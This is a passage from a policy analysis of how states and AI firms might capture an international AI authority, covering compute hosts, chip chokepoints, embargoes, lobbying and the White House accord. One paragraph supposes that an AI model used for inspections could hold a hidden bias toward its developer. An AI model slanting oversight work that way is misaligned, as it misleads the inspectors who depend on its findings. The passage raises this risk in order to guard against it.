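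The Emirati government can switch off the campus, and the American government can block replacements for its chips. June Park, a political economist quoted by EnterpriseAM, expects Abu Dhabi to keep its current status rather than restructure the two firms. Saudi Arabia is in a weaker position because it relies on licenses that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user.

The relationship gives the UAE some influence in return. Its investments in the United States exceed $1 trillion, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether an Emirati purchase of 49 percent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture affected the chip approvals. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that the "lock-in" between American cloud companies and the Gulf makes a full reversal of the partnership hard to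 imagine. If he is right, much of the UAE's influence comes from its money, and hosting is only part of what it offers.

War has made the sites less dependable. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and the Iranian military named Stargate as a target in a video in April. Stan (2026) reports in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that the government is now replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites. This makes the buildings harder to destroy, but every site needs its own grid connection and cooling, and large training runs work best when the chips are close together. Inspectors would also have more places to visit.

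If an inspectorate existed and suspected a forbidden run in a G42 building, the UAE could delay visas or deny entry. If the United States wanted the run stopped, it could let the firms' access to chips lapse, leaving the UAE with a few years of aging machines and no replacements. If the United States was content to let the run continue, the UAE could probably hold out, because its protector is also among the states most able to punish it. The UAE's power to block enforcement would therefore depend largely on US support.

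### When the machines belong to the authority

An authority that owned buildings or computers would want legal protection for them. Most international bodies have a headquarters agreement, a treaty with the state that hosts them. The UN's 1947 agreement with the United States makes its headquarters district in New York inviolable, so American police, soldiers and judges may not enter on official business without the Secretary-General's consent. A 1946 convention protects UN property from search and seizure wherever it is and whoever holds it. Under the same terms, an AI authority could claim immunity for its own chips even in a rented building. The 1947 agreement also requires American authorities, if the electricity supply fails, to treat the UN's needs as equal to those of their own essential agencies.

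The closest existing arrangement for computers is Estonia's. Since 2019 it has kept copies of core government databases in a Luxembourg data center that Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval. Jesse Marks, a consultant interviewed by EnterpriseAM, thinks it is a lot to ask a country to host sensitive computing that it can neither see nor own. He adds that whoever controls a data center can in theory see what runs inside it. Luxembourg would also gain far less by seizing Estonia's backups than a host could gain by seizing the world's strongest AI models.

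Such immunity has practical limits. It covers only the authority's own premises, so inspectors would need a separate agreement to enter a private company's data center. The host also keeps control of its borders. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. Moving a gigawatt of chips would take longer than the few weeks needed to move a meeting. A treaty also cannot stop a government willing to break it. In August 2024, the Houthi authorities in Yemen forced their way into the UN human rights office in Sana'a and took its documents and vehicles.

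### Which degree of capture each case allows

A state that hosts only data centers the authority inspects can obstruct the authority by refusing entry to inspectors. How effective this is depends on whether the other members would carry on without that state. If the United States refused, the inspectors would see at most 28 percent of the compute. If China refused, they would still see about 90 percent, but the United States would have little reason to accept inspections if its main rival had escaped them. If the UAE or Malaysia refused, the inspectors would lose access to a few percent at most, and the other members could wait.

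A host would find it harder to steer the authority. It could speed up inspections of a foreign tenant and delay those of its own companies. Malaysia could do this to Alibaba, perhaps at Washington's urging. But a host could do this only to rivals with machines on its territory, and the machines that the United States would most like to inspect are in China. A host could not take over the authority, because the authority keeps nothing on the site worth commanding. The same limit applies to hosts under the council that Scher and colleagues propose.

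If the authority were a custodian, with its own machines and models in one country, that country's troops could surround the site, keep out the foreign staff and keep the machines running. The remote switch in the plan for multi-sovereign deterrence would come too late if the host had already copied the weights. Splitting the machines between two rival countries would limit each host to seizing half the chips, but if both sites ran the same models, each host could still take a complete copy. To prevent that, the custodian would have to keep different models at different sites, which would make the system less useful.

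A small neutral country looks like a safer host than a great power. Austria has hosted the IAEA since 1957 without gaining any obvious hold over its decisions. A small host would have trouble using stolen models at scale without its own chips and engineers, and it would face opposition from every other member. But it could do little to stop a stronger country from seizing the site. A great power could defend the machines better, but it could also more easily keep them for itself.

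### Rating the hosts

The table uses the earlier scale. The first leverage column covers data centers that the authority only inspects, and the second covers a custodian's own machines on the state's territory.

| Host | Motive | Leverage: inspected sites | Leverage: authority's machines | Most it could probably achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High | High | High | Blocking, or takeover of a custodian |
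| China | High | High | High | Blocking, or takeover of a custodian |
| UAE | Medium | Low alone, medium with American support | Medium | Blocking with American support |
| European Union | Medium | Low | Medium | Delay |
| Malaysia | Medium | Low | Medium | Delay, or steering against foreign tenants |
| Small neutral state | Low | Low | Medium | Delay, or opening the door to a stronger state |

China gets the same rating as the United States despite having far less compute, because an authority without China would fail at its main job and only China can grant access to its territory. Threatening to withhold chips is also less effective against China because it already faces American export controls, although the November 2026 rules on rented compute may still hurt it.

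The EU's rating reflects its small share of the data centers and the number of governments that would have to agree to refuse inspectors. A single member state could refuse them sooner, but it would host even less. The UAE's rating would rise most if it could buy comparable chips elsewhere. For now, no rival matches Nvidia's best chips for training, and AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same American approval.

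## How much power would the chip-making states have?

The chips in a data center go out of date within a few years, so every host state depends on the countries that make new ones. Those countries could stop a rival's computing power from growing but could not switch off the chips it already has. Only the United States controls enough of the supply chain to stop a major rival's growth largely on its own, and China has shown with its rare-earth controls that it can retaliate.

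### Who controls each step

A few actors dominate some steps of chip production, including design and fabrication, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

American companies design almost all AI chips. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of shipments in the last quarter of 2025, puts Nvidia's share of the computing power shipped by the five largest designers at 65.5 percent. Google, AMD and Amazon bring the American share to 97 percent, and China's Huawei has the other 3 percent. The chart omits smaller designers, some of them Chinese, so the real American share is somewhat lower. Most designers lay out their chips with software from Synopsys and Cadence, both American, or from a formerly American firm that Germany's Siemens bought in 2017.

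Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. ASML worked on the technology for about two decades before chipmakers began mass production with it around 2019. Its machines contain German mirrors and a light source built in San Diego.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, nearly all of them in factories owned by TSMC. TSMC announced a plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began making advanced chips there in late 2024, so it took more than four years to copy part of its own production abroad, even though it already knew how to do the work.

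An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, sold roughly four-fifths of it in 2025, and the American company Micron sold most of the rest. If South Korean supply stopped, AI chip output would fall as soon as chipmakers had used up their stocks.

Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive coating (photoresist) for EUV machines, more than half of the world's silicon wafers, and many specialized tools. Japan tried to use this position in July 2019, when it tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labor. Korean firms found other suppliers for some of the materials and kept their factories running, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

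| Step | Main state | Position | Estimated time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | About 97 percent of AI compute from the five largest designers | 2 to 4 years |
| Design software | United States | Two of the three main suppliers | 5 years or more |
| EUV lithography | Netherlands | Only supplier | 10 years or more |
| Fabrication | Taiwan | Most AI chips | 4 to 6 years |
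| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | About four-fifths | 2 to 4 years |
| Photoresist, wafers, tools | Japan | Most EUV photoresist, over half of wafers | 2 to 5 years |
| Rare-earth refining | China | Probably about 90 percent | 3 to 7 years |

The replacement times are rough judgments that assume a group of rich countries works together and can still buy everything else. Replacing every step at once would take longer. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled today's AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

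### Why an embargo works slowly

A country that loses its chip supply keeps the chips it has. If its stock of compute would otherwise have grown g-fold in a year, a one-year embargo removes 1 − 1/g of the compute it would have had. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents sold. At that growth rate, a one-year embargo removes two thirds.

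Growth has since slowed. Epoch AI now puts the growth in quarterly additions at about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which doubles them every nine months. This is the growth of new supply, so it has to go through the stock first:

- stock at the end of 2024: 20 ÷ 3 = 6.7 million
- additions in 2025: 20 − 6.7 = 13.3 million
- additions in 2026 at the new rate: 13.3 × 2.5 = 33.3 million
- stock at the end of 2026: 20 + 33.3 = 53.3 million, so g is about 2.7

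An embargo throughout 2026 would therefore have removed about 63 percent of what a country growing at the world's pace would have had by the end of the year. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, g will approach 2.5 and the loss from a year-long embargo will approach 60 percent. At that rate, an embargo would remove about 20 percent after three months and 84 percent after two years.

The first months might hurt even less, because buyers take time to install chips. If the delay is one quarter, as Epoch AI assumes in its reference case, about 4 million of the 20 million chips sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. Chips also last for several years, and Epoch AI expects in *AI Chip Sales* that retirements will have little effect on the total while the stock is growing quickly.

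China would lose less than the formula suggests because it makes some of its own chips. Epoch's smuggling estimate implies that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. According to the Voronoi chart, Huawei shipped 132,000 in one quarter, a rate of about 530,000 a year, which would expand China's stock by about a quarter without imports. A complete embargo would therefore remove just over half of what growth at the world's pace would have given it. Huawei's chips are still a poor replacement for Nvidia's at the largest scale. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

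An embargo would do almost nothing to stop a small violation. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week. At that rate, 1,600 H100s, less than a tenth of one percent of China's stock, could reach the 10²⁴ limit in about a week if linking them caused no loss of speed. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to find existing chips as well as track new ones. They argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so even a small share of a large stock could be too many.

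The exporters' leverage also depends on rapid growth in AI spending, and Epoch AI warns that nothing guarantees this will continue after 2026. If the world's stock of AI chips grew by only half in a year, a one-year embargo would leave it just a third smaller than it would otherwise have been. An authority that halted large training runs would probably reduce demand for new chips and so weaken the exporters.

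### How American law reaches foreign chips

The United States makes few of the most advanced chips, but its export rules cover many that other countries make. The main one, the foreign direct product rule, applies to foreign-made chips going to particular buyers or countries if the designers used certain American technology or software, or if the factory used certain American equipment. Nearly every advanced factory uses machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA, so a Taiwanese company can need an American license to sell a Taiwanese chip to a Chinese customer.

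In 2020, the United States expanded the rule to cut off Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying the company that September. In 2022, Washington extended the rule to advanced AI chips bound for China, and in 2024 to high-bandwidth memory, which is mostly Korean. A manufacturer that ignored the rule could lose access to American machines and spare parts, without which it would soon have trouble keeping its factories running. The United States therefore has partial control over Taiwan's and South Korea's chokepoints.

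The Dutch government is more independent of Washington. In 2018, it licensed the sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, but the license lapsed the next year. After American lobbying, the government did not renew it, so ASML never shipped the machine. The American equipment rules of December 2024 exempted Dutch and Japanese exporters whose governments ran their own controls, so Washington would probably need to persuade The Hague to cut off a new target. The effect would be slow, because machines already in factories would keep printing chips. Refusing to repair them would work sooner.

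Washington can bear the economic cost of its chip export controls. Epoch AI estimates that the weaker chips Nvidia designed for China made up about 15 percent of its sales while their export was legal, from late 2022 to October 2023 and again from about February 2024 to April 2025. Nvidia bears most of that loss, though it can lobby against the controls. The rules also change often, as these dates show, so a country that relies on American chips has to plan around American policy as well as any international agency's verdicts.

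This would matter most to an inspectorate, whose main penalty is the loss of chip imports. If it found that a state friendly to the United States had hidden a training run, Washington could keep granting export licenses, and the penalty would fail unless Taiwan or South Korea refused to ship. If it cleared a rival of the United States, Washington could still hold up that rival's chips. In both cases American officials would decide who was penalized, even though the agency had done its job properly.

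The same penalty would hardly work against the United States. TSMC would have to stop supplying Nvidia and Apple, its most important customers, and Taiwan would risk losing its arms supplier. The Netherlands could stop sending EUV machines to American factories, but ASML would risk losing the light sources it gets from the United States. An inspectorate that relied on chip exports for enforcement would therefore find it hard to punish the United States, the leading exporter.

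### China's rare-earth controls

Washington does not share control of the chokepoints in minerals. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who want democracies to pool their strengths in AI, say the chokepoints in critical minerals lie outside the democratic world. Rare earths are 17 metallic elements used in magnets, electronics and weapons. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) puts China's share of world refining at more than 90 percent, while *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA na disputa* (2026), in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, puts it at about 70 percent. The higher figure is probably nearer the truth for refining, because the lower one is close to the usual estimate of China's share of mining.

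China began requiring licenses for exports of seven rare earths in April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs. The next month, the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China. In June the two governments agreed that China would speed up rare-earth licenses, and in July the United States lifted the software restrictions. This is the clearest case of a state using its control of minerals to regain access to a step in the chip supply chain.

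In October 2025, China restricted five more elements and, for the first time, claimed control over some foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift compares this claim to the way the United States has long treated semiconductors. The rules required case-by-case review for the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. An authority that wanted Dutch or Japanese machines for its own factories might therefore have needed Beijing's permission too.

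The threat worked quickly. After Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October, China suspended the new rules for a year. According to Exame, the United States agreed to hold off on an extra 100 percent tariff due to start in November. The United States also suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to firms at least half owned by blacklisted companies. China kept its April licensing system, and the United States kept its controls on Nvidia's best chips.

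It is hard to say how much of this was due to rare earths, since the deal covered many other disputes. The gains were also temporary. On November 9, 2026, China extended the suspension only until January 10, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). About two weeks later, the United States announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on China, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China has also postponed until January 27 its ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but it still prohibits exports for American military use. Many observers saw the ban, introduced in December 2024, as retaliation for new American controls on chip technology.

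China could threaten the exporters that an AI authority relies on to punish violations. If exporters such as Taiwan and the Netherlands risked losing magnets and materials each time they enforced an embargo, some would ask for a milder verdict. The threat would weaken over time because chipmakers use fairly small amounts of rare earths, which they can stockpile, and because the United States and its allies are paying for new refineries. For the next few years, it would probably still be strong enough to win exemptions for China. It would be much less useful for directing inspectors at anyone else.

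### Taiwan

Taiwan is the hardest chip supplier to replace quickly and to fit into a treaty, because China claims the island as its territory and most governments do not recognize it as a state. Under Article I of the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, only parties may own or operate chip factories whose products could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Taken literally, this rule would outlaw the factories that make most of the world's AI chips if Taiwan could not join.

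Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent for Taiwan. Its government ratified the NPT in 1970 but lost China's UN seat to Beijing the next year, and they treat it as a non-party that considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. Taiwan admits IAEA inspectors to its nuclear sites under a safeguards agreement with the agency and the United States. It could likewise declare itself bound by an AI agreement and open its facilities to routine and surprise inspections.

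The precedent has worked, in large part because of American pressure. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence of a secret weapons program, the United States made Taiwan shut down the reactor at the program's center. Washington could do that partly because it supplied Taiwan's nuclear fuel and protected the island. Taiwan is the supplier of chips, however, so withholding American exports would hurt American companies too.

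The AI agreement would also give Beijing a much larger role than it has in Taiwan's nuclear inspections. China would hold a veto in the Executive Council, and Taiwan would have no vote. Scher and colleagues expect that states with particular leverage over AI development may later join the Council, but China could block Taiwan's admission. Chinese and American inspectors would both have to approve each monitored run. If that rule applied in Taiwan, Chinese officials could stop Taiwanese research projects, so Taiwan would almost certainly demand a different arrangement.

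Taiwan could bargain by threatening to stop supplying chips, but the United States already stops TSMC from selling its best AI chips to China, so a stoppage would mainly hurt Taiwan's protector. It would also cut off Taiwan's most valuable export. Taiwan could use its position to insist on neutral inspectors and protection for TSMC's trade secrets, and Washington would have good reason to support these demands. Taiwan could do little to influence inspections elsewhere.

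### Rating the chip-making states

The ratings cover only the power each state gets from its place in the supply chain, so China's rating is lower here than its rating as a host.

| State | Motive | Leverage | Most it could probably achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High | High | Blocking, or steering an inspectorate's penalties |
| China | High | Medium | Blocking |
| Taiwan | High | Low alone, medium with American support | Better inspection terms |
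| South Korea | Medium | Medium | Delay, or lenient treatment of its own firms |
| Netherlands | Low | Medium | Delay |
| Japan | Low | Low to medium | Delay |

The Netherlands has the product that is hardest to replace, but its leverage is only medium because ASML depends on American parts and a refusal to sell new machines would take years to reduce the supply of chips. South Korea could cause a shortage faster, but it would damage its own largest export industry, and Micron would gain customers. China's leverage is medium because its rare earths are important but needed only in small amounts.

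The four smaller suppliers, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, would have more power if they acted together. If they all refused to enforce an embargo that Washington wanted, the United States would have to punish four allies whose products its own AI companies need. They could also insist that the authority publish its evidence before they stopped any shipments. But they compete with one another for American orders, and three of them depend on American troops or weapons for defense against China or North Korea.

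A custodian would depend more on the chip-making states than an inspectorate would. If it held most of the world's advanced compute, it would need a steady supply of new chips to stay ahead of anyone who defied it. At current growth rates, after a year without new chips it would have about 40 percent of the compute it had planned for, while a state that kept its own supply would be catching up.

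## Could the firms that supply chips, cloud services and models capture it?

The firms that supply AI's chips, data centers and models would probably be better at weakening an authority's rules than at running the authority. They would have the most influence while governments were drafting the rules, because officials would need their help to make them workable. But the firms want different things, depending mostly on what they sell.

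Many of these firms sell more than one of these products. Google designs chips, rents out data centers and trains models. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google both own parts of Anthropic.

### Chip designers and chipmakers

Nvidia gets roughly nine tenths of its revenue from data centers, so a halt to large training runs would threaten most of its business. TSMC would suffer less because it also makes the processors in phones and laptops, and AI chips brought in a little under a fifth of its revenue in 2025. TSMC is harder to replace than Nvidia but has less reason to fight the rules.

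Nvidia would want high thresholds, so that its customers could keep training larger models. It might also sell monitoring equipment to the authority, but those sales would offset little lost business. If the authority paid $1,000, an invented price, for a monitoring device on each of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, counting each as one chip, it would spend $20 billion. That equals the price of about 645,000 chips at roughly $31,000 each, based on the figures Scher and colleagues use.

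- device sales: 20 million × $1,000 = $20 billion
- lost chip sales that would cancel this out: $20 billion ÷ $31,000 = about 650,000 chips

That is only about 5 percent of the chips added in 2025. A treaty that slowed the growth of AI even slightly would cost Nvidia more than the company could earn from helping to enforce it.

Nvidia has already resisted controls built into its products. In 2025, members of Congress proposed requiring exported AI chips to report their location, and Nvidia published a statement against putting "kill switches" or "backdoors" in chips. Later that year it developed software that estimates a chip's location, but made it optional for customers. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a system of restraint that relies on monitoring hardware to check that nobody uses it for forbidden training. A chip designer could delay such monitoring by raising one technical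 objection after another, because it knows its own chips best.

The cloud companies would oppose Nvidia on some of these questions. Google and Amazon design their own chips partly to avoid paying Nvidia's prices, so a rule that made Nvidia's monitoring technology the world standard would put them at a disadvantage.

### Cloud operators

Strict rules might bring the big cloud operators more customers. If owners had to move even small clusters into declared facilities, as Scher and colleagues propose, many universities and small companies would need space in someone else's building. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together receive just over 60 percent of global spending on cloud infrastructure, already have the buildings, guards and staff.

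These firms would lose some business from training, but Barnett's version of the rules would still allow people to run existing models, which also takes a lot of chips. The operators would worry most about inspectors seeing their customers' secrets.

An inspector would need a cloud operator's records of who rented which chips and for how long. Google's cloud customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's own. Google could report a rival's suspicious training run within an hour but spend a month reviewing its own before reporting it. Even if every report were accurate, the authority would investigate Google's competitors first. The authority could limit this mild form of steering by comparing the operator's records with electricity use, and customers could move to another cloud if they suspected it.

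### Model developers

A strict limit on new training would most benefit the developer with the best model when it took effect, because that developer could keep selling its model while rivals were forbidden to train a better one. The second-best developer would want a higher limit or a later start. Even a small change in the limit could decide who benefits. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have allowed DeepSeek-V3's training run but not GPT-4's.

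Licensing would also favor large developers, because they can afford lawyers and testers and spread the cost over many customers. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended a White House meeting in August 2026 on how the government would regulate the most advanced models. The government did not publish the rules, and smaller laboratories were unhappy about it.

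Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing any specific proposal. The leading AI companies are a partial exception. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary government review of advanced models before their release, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it. The signed order was much weaker than a leaked draft, with the review cut from 90 days to 30, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). A consultant quoted there says that Trump had delayed signing after pushback from the industry, including from David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser. There is no sign that the three companies asked for the cut.

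### Who wanted to slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing down until safety work and independent oversight caught up. According to Stokel-Walker, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. Huang rejected calls for a pause, and Zuckerberg said each laboratory should set its own pace, according to 24h's *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*, a Vietnamese account of American press reports.

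This split partly follows the companies' interests. Nvidia would lose sales in a slowdown whichever laboratory was ahead, and Meta had been trying to catch up with the leaders. Vice President JD Vance warned that calls for more regulation could be a "Trojan horse" for companies that would benefit from the new rules. But Musk supported the slowdown although xAI was also behind. Amodei was writing about the dangers of AI accidents in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic, so he may well be sincere even if he gains from the policy.

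The developers who want to slow down have another reason to welcome an authority. Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development. A treaty could impose the same limit lawfully, so the leading laboratories would have good reason to support an authority and then compete over where it set the thresholds.

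### What the firms could withhold

An inspectorate would buy few chips, so Nvidia could not do it much harm by refusing to sell. A custodian would be more vulnerable because it would need millions of them. But a supplier that cut off its largest customer would lose a lot of revenue, and its home government might order it to resume deliveries.

Expertise is harder to replace. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, writes that about 20 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry two decades ago, compared with around 70 percent today. In 2021, Google spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind, as much as the U.S. government allocated to all non-defense academic research on AI. Barnett adds that few researchers can advance the most powerful models. An authority would need some of the same people to judge whether a company's training code hid a forbidden method, and would probably have to hire or borrow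 them from the companies.

Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that the companies already know far more than the governments and international bodies meant to keep them in check. He also complained that they call for global cooperation but have not taken a meaningful part in the UN's discussions. Some do take part in other forums, such as the AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency launched in July 2026. Its more than 40 founding members include people from Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

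The authority would probably also use AI models, since reading the training code and activity records of thousands of clusters would take an enormous staff. A developer's model could have a hidden bias toward its maker. The authority could reduce this risk by giving the same task to models from several rival companies and investigating when they disagreed. If a competitor's model could do the work, the authority could also drop a supplier within weeks, so no single developer would have much leverage. But developers share some interests, such as keeping their training methods secret, and switching between their models would not help if all were biased in the same direction.

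A developer would gain more leverage if the authority built its whole inspection system around that developer's model. Replacing the model might then take a year or more, and the developer would know which weaknesses the inspectors had trouble detecting.

### Lobbying money

In 2025, Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying the U.S. federal government, and Amazon spent more than $15 million. Nvidia spent nearly $5 million, up from $640,000 the year before. OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. These figures cover everything the companies lobbied on, including taxes and privacy.

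The industry puts larger sums into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Meta set aside $65 million for its own political groups. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safety rules. Much of the industry's money therefore goes into opposing other parts of the industry.

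Money like this would mainly influence national governments, since a world body has no elections to spend it on. Blocking membership would be cheapest in the United States, which can join a formal treaty only if two thirds of the senators voting agree. If all 100 voted, the firms would need 34 votes against the treaty to keep the country out. They would have to win over several governments or the secretariat to steer the authority once it existed, and their rivals would be trying to do the same.

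Park and Stone's study of lobbying over IMF programs suggests that a narrow request might do better than a broad one. An AI company would probably get further by asking the authority to change how it counts linked chips than by asking it to leave the industry alone, because few voters or legislators would notice the change.

### The White House accord

American companies have already helped write their own oversight. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

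Zuckerberg got the idea for the pledge at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, according to a source in Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (2026). He had talked there with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg then discussed a set of principles with Huang and sent the other executives a draft, and that Huang helped win them over. The two men who most clearly opposed a coordinated slowdown therefore did much of the work on the industry's main safety pledge.

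In August, according to 24h, Zuckerberg argued against a proposal for an independent AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the nonprofit that regulates American stockbrokers.

Each company that signed promised four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
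- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of its board, which receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it has no penalties and no agency to supervise it, and leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* likewise finds no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine. The main criticism from Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) is that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

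Auditors also have commercial interests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reasonably asks who will audit the AI auditors, but her own firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain business from rules that required them.

The best evidence on who should choose the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. Economists including Esther Duflo and Michael Greenstone ran a two-year experiment with the state's regulator. For a random group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at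 once, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the factories. AI audits are also harder to repeat, since there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. Even so, the results give an AI authority good reason to assign and pay the auditors itself.

The accord may shape later rules, though it was not itself a case of capture because there was no regulator with a mandate to subvert. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can come to define reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them. If American negotiators used the accord as their first draft of an international standard, the companies would have written part of the authority's rules before its first meeting. Stone's account of the IMF suggests this would be a valuable advantage, because the staff's loan proposal there usually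 decides the outcome.

The companies have not settled the matter, though. The accord says its steps may become law "over time". Jay Clayton, who leads the federal task force on AI, told an interviewer in October that people want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force is considering whether to make companies report incidents. Its outside participants include Sacks, the investor who had objected to the longer review of new models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

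### Seabed mining and shipping

A firm that cannot get what it wants from a large government may do better with a small one. The International Seabed Authority, which controls mining on the ocean floor outside national waters, accepts applications from private companies only if a member state sponsors them. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that wants to collect metal-rich rocks from the Pacific seabed, works through a subsidiary sponsored by Nauru, an island state of about 12,000 people. Nauru's sponsorship also gave the company access to areas reserved for developing countries.

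In June 2021, Nauru used a clause that gave the Seabed Authority two years to finish its mining rules. After that, the Authority's Council would have to consider applications even if the rules weren't finished. Nauru had almost no other influence over seabed policy, yet it set a deadline for about 170 governments and the European Union. The procedure also favors applicants because, if the technical commission recommends a mining plan, the Council must approve it unless two thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in each of the Council's groups of states.

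The plan still failed to get the company a mining permit. Nauru helped the company force the question onto the agenda but could not get enough other governments to agree. The Council missed the July 2023 deadline and approved no mining, and by 2025 almost 40 states wanted a pause or a ban. That April, the company instead applied for a permit from the United States, which has never joined the seabed treaty.

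Shipping companies have had more lasting influence at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates ships. Many of the world's ships are registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, wherever their owners live. Many IMO treaties take effect only when states with a large enough share of the world's shipping have ratified them, which gives these three countries unusual influence. Company employees can also sit on national delegations. InfluenceMap, a research group that tracks corporate lobbying, found in 2017 that nearly a third of the countries at a recent meeting of the IMO's environment committee had business representatives in their delegations.

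A small state can take back influence it has lent to a firm. For years, the American company that runs the Marshall Islands' ship registry also helped to represent the country. When the foreign minister, Tony de Brum, went to London in 2015 to ask for limits on ships' emissions, the company was reluctant to give him the country's seat, according to a later New York Times investigation. He spoke anyway, and the Marshall Islands became one of the strongest supporters of a charge on emissions.

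Large states can also block measures that firms support. By October 2025, the main association of shipowners supported a global charge on ships' emissions. The United States threatened to impose tariffs and visa restrictions on countries that voted for it, and the members of the International Maritime Organization voted 57 to 49 to put off the decision for a year.

A similar partnership is possible in AI. A developer could build a data center in a small member state, pay for the state's technical advisers and put company lawyers on its delegation. On the fifteen-seat council in the model treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a small elected state might cast the eighth and deciding vote. Sponsoring a small state would gain a developer very little under the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose.

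AI differs from shipping and seabed mining in several ways. A shipowner can change a ship's flag in days, but a new data center takes about two years to build even in the UAE, and would still need chips that the United States can withhold. Canada had little at stake when The Metals Company turned to Nauru, whereas Washington would care a great deal if an American laboratory moved its largest training runs to an island.

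Delay would help AI developers, because they can keep training until someone forbids it. Seabed miners cannot start until the rules are ready, so the arguments in Jamaica held The Metals Company back. A small state that only slowed the drafting of AI rules would be far more useful to developers than Nauru was to The Metals Company.

The seabed regime also has a useful safeguard. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that rich and poor states have the same duty to supervise the companies they sponsor. The judges wanted to stop companies from seeking out the most lenient sponsor. An AI treaty could set the same duty for every host and home state.

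### Rating the firms

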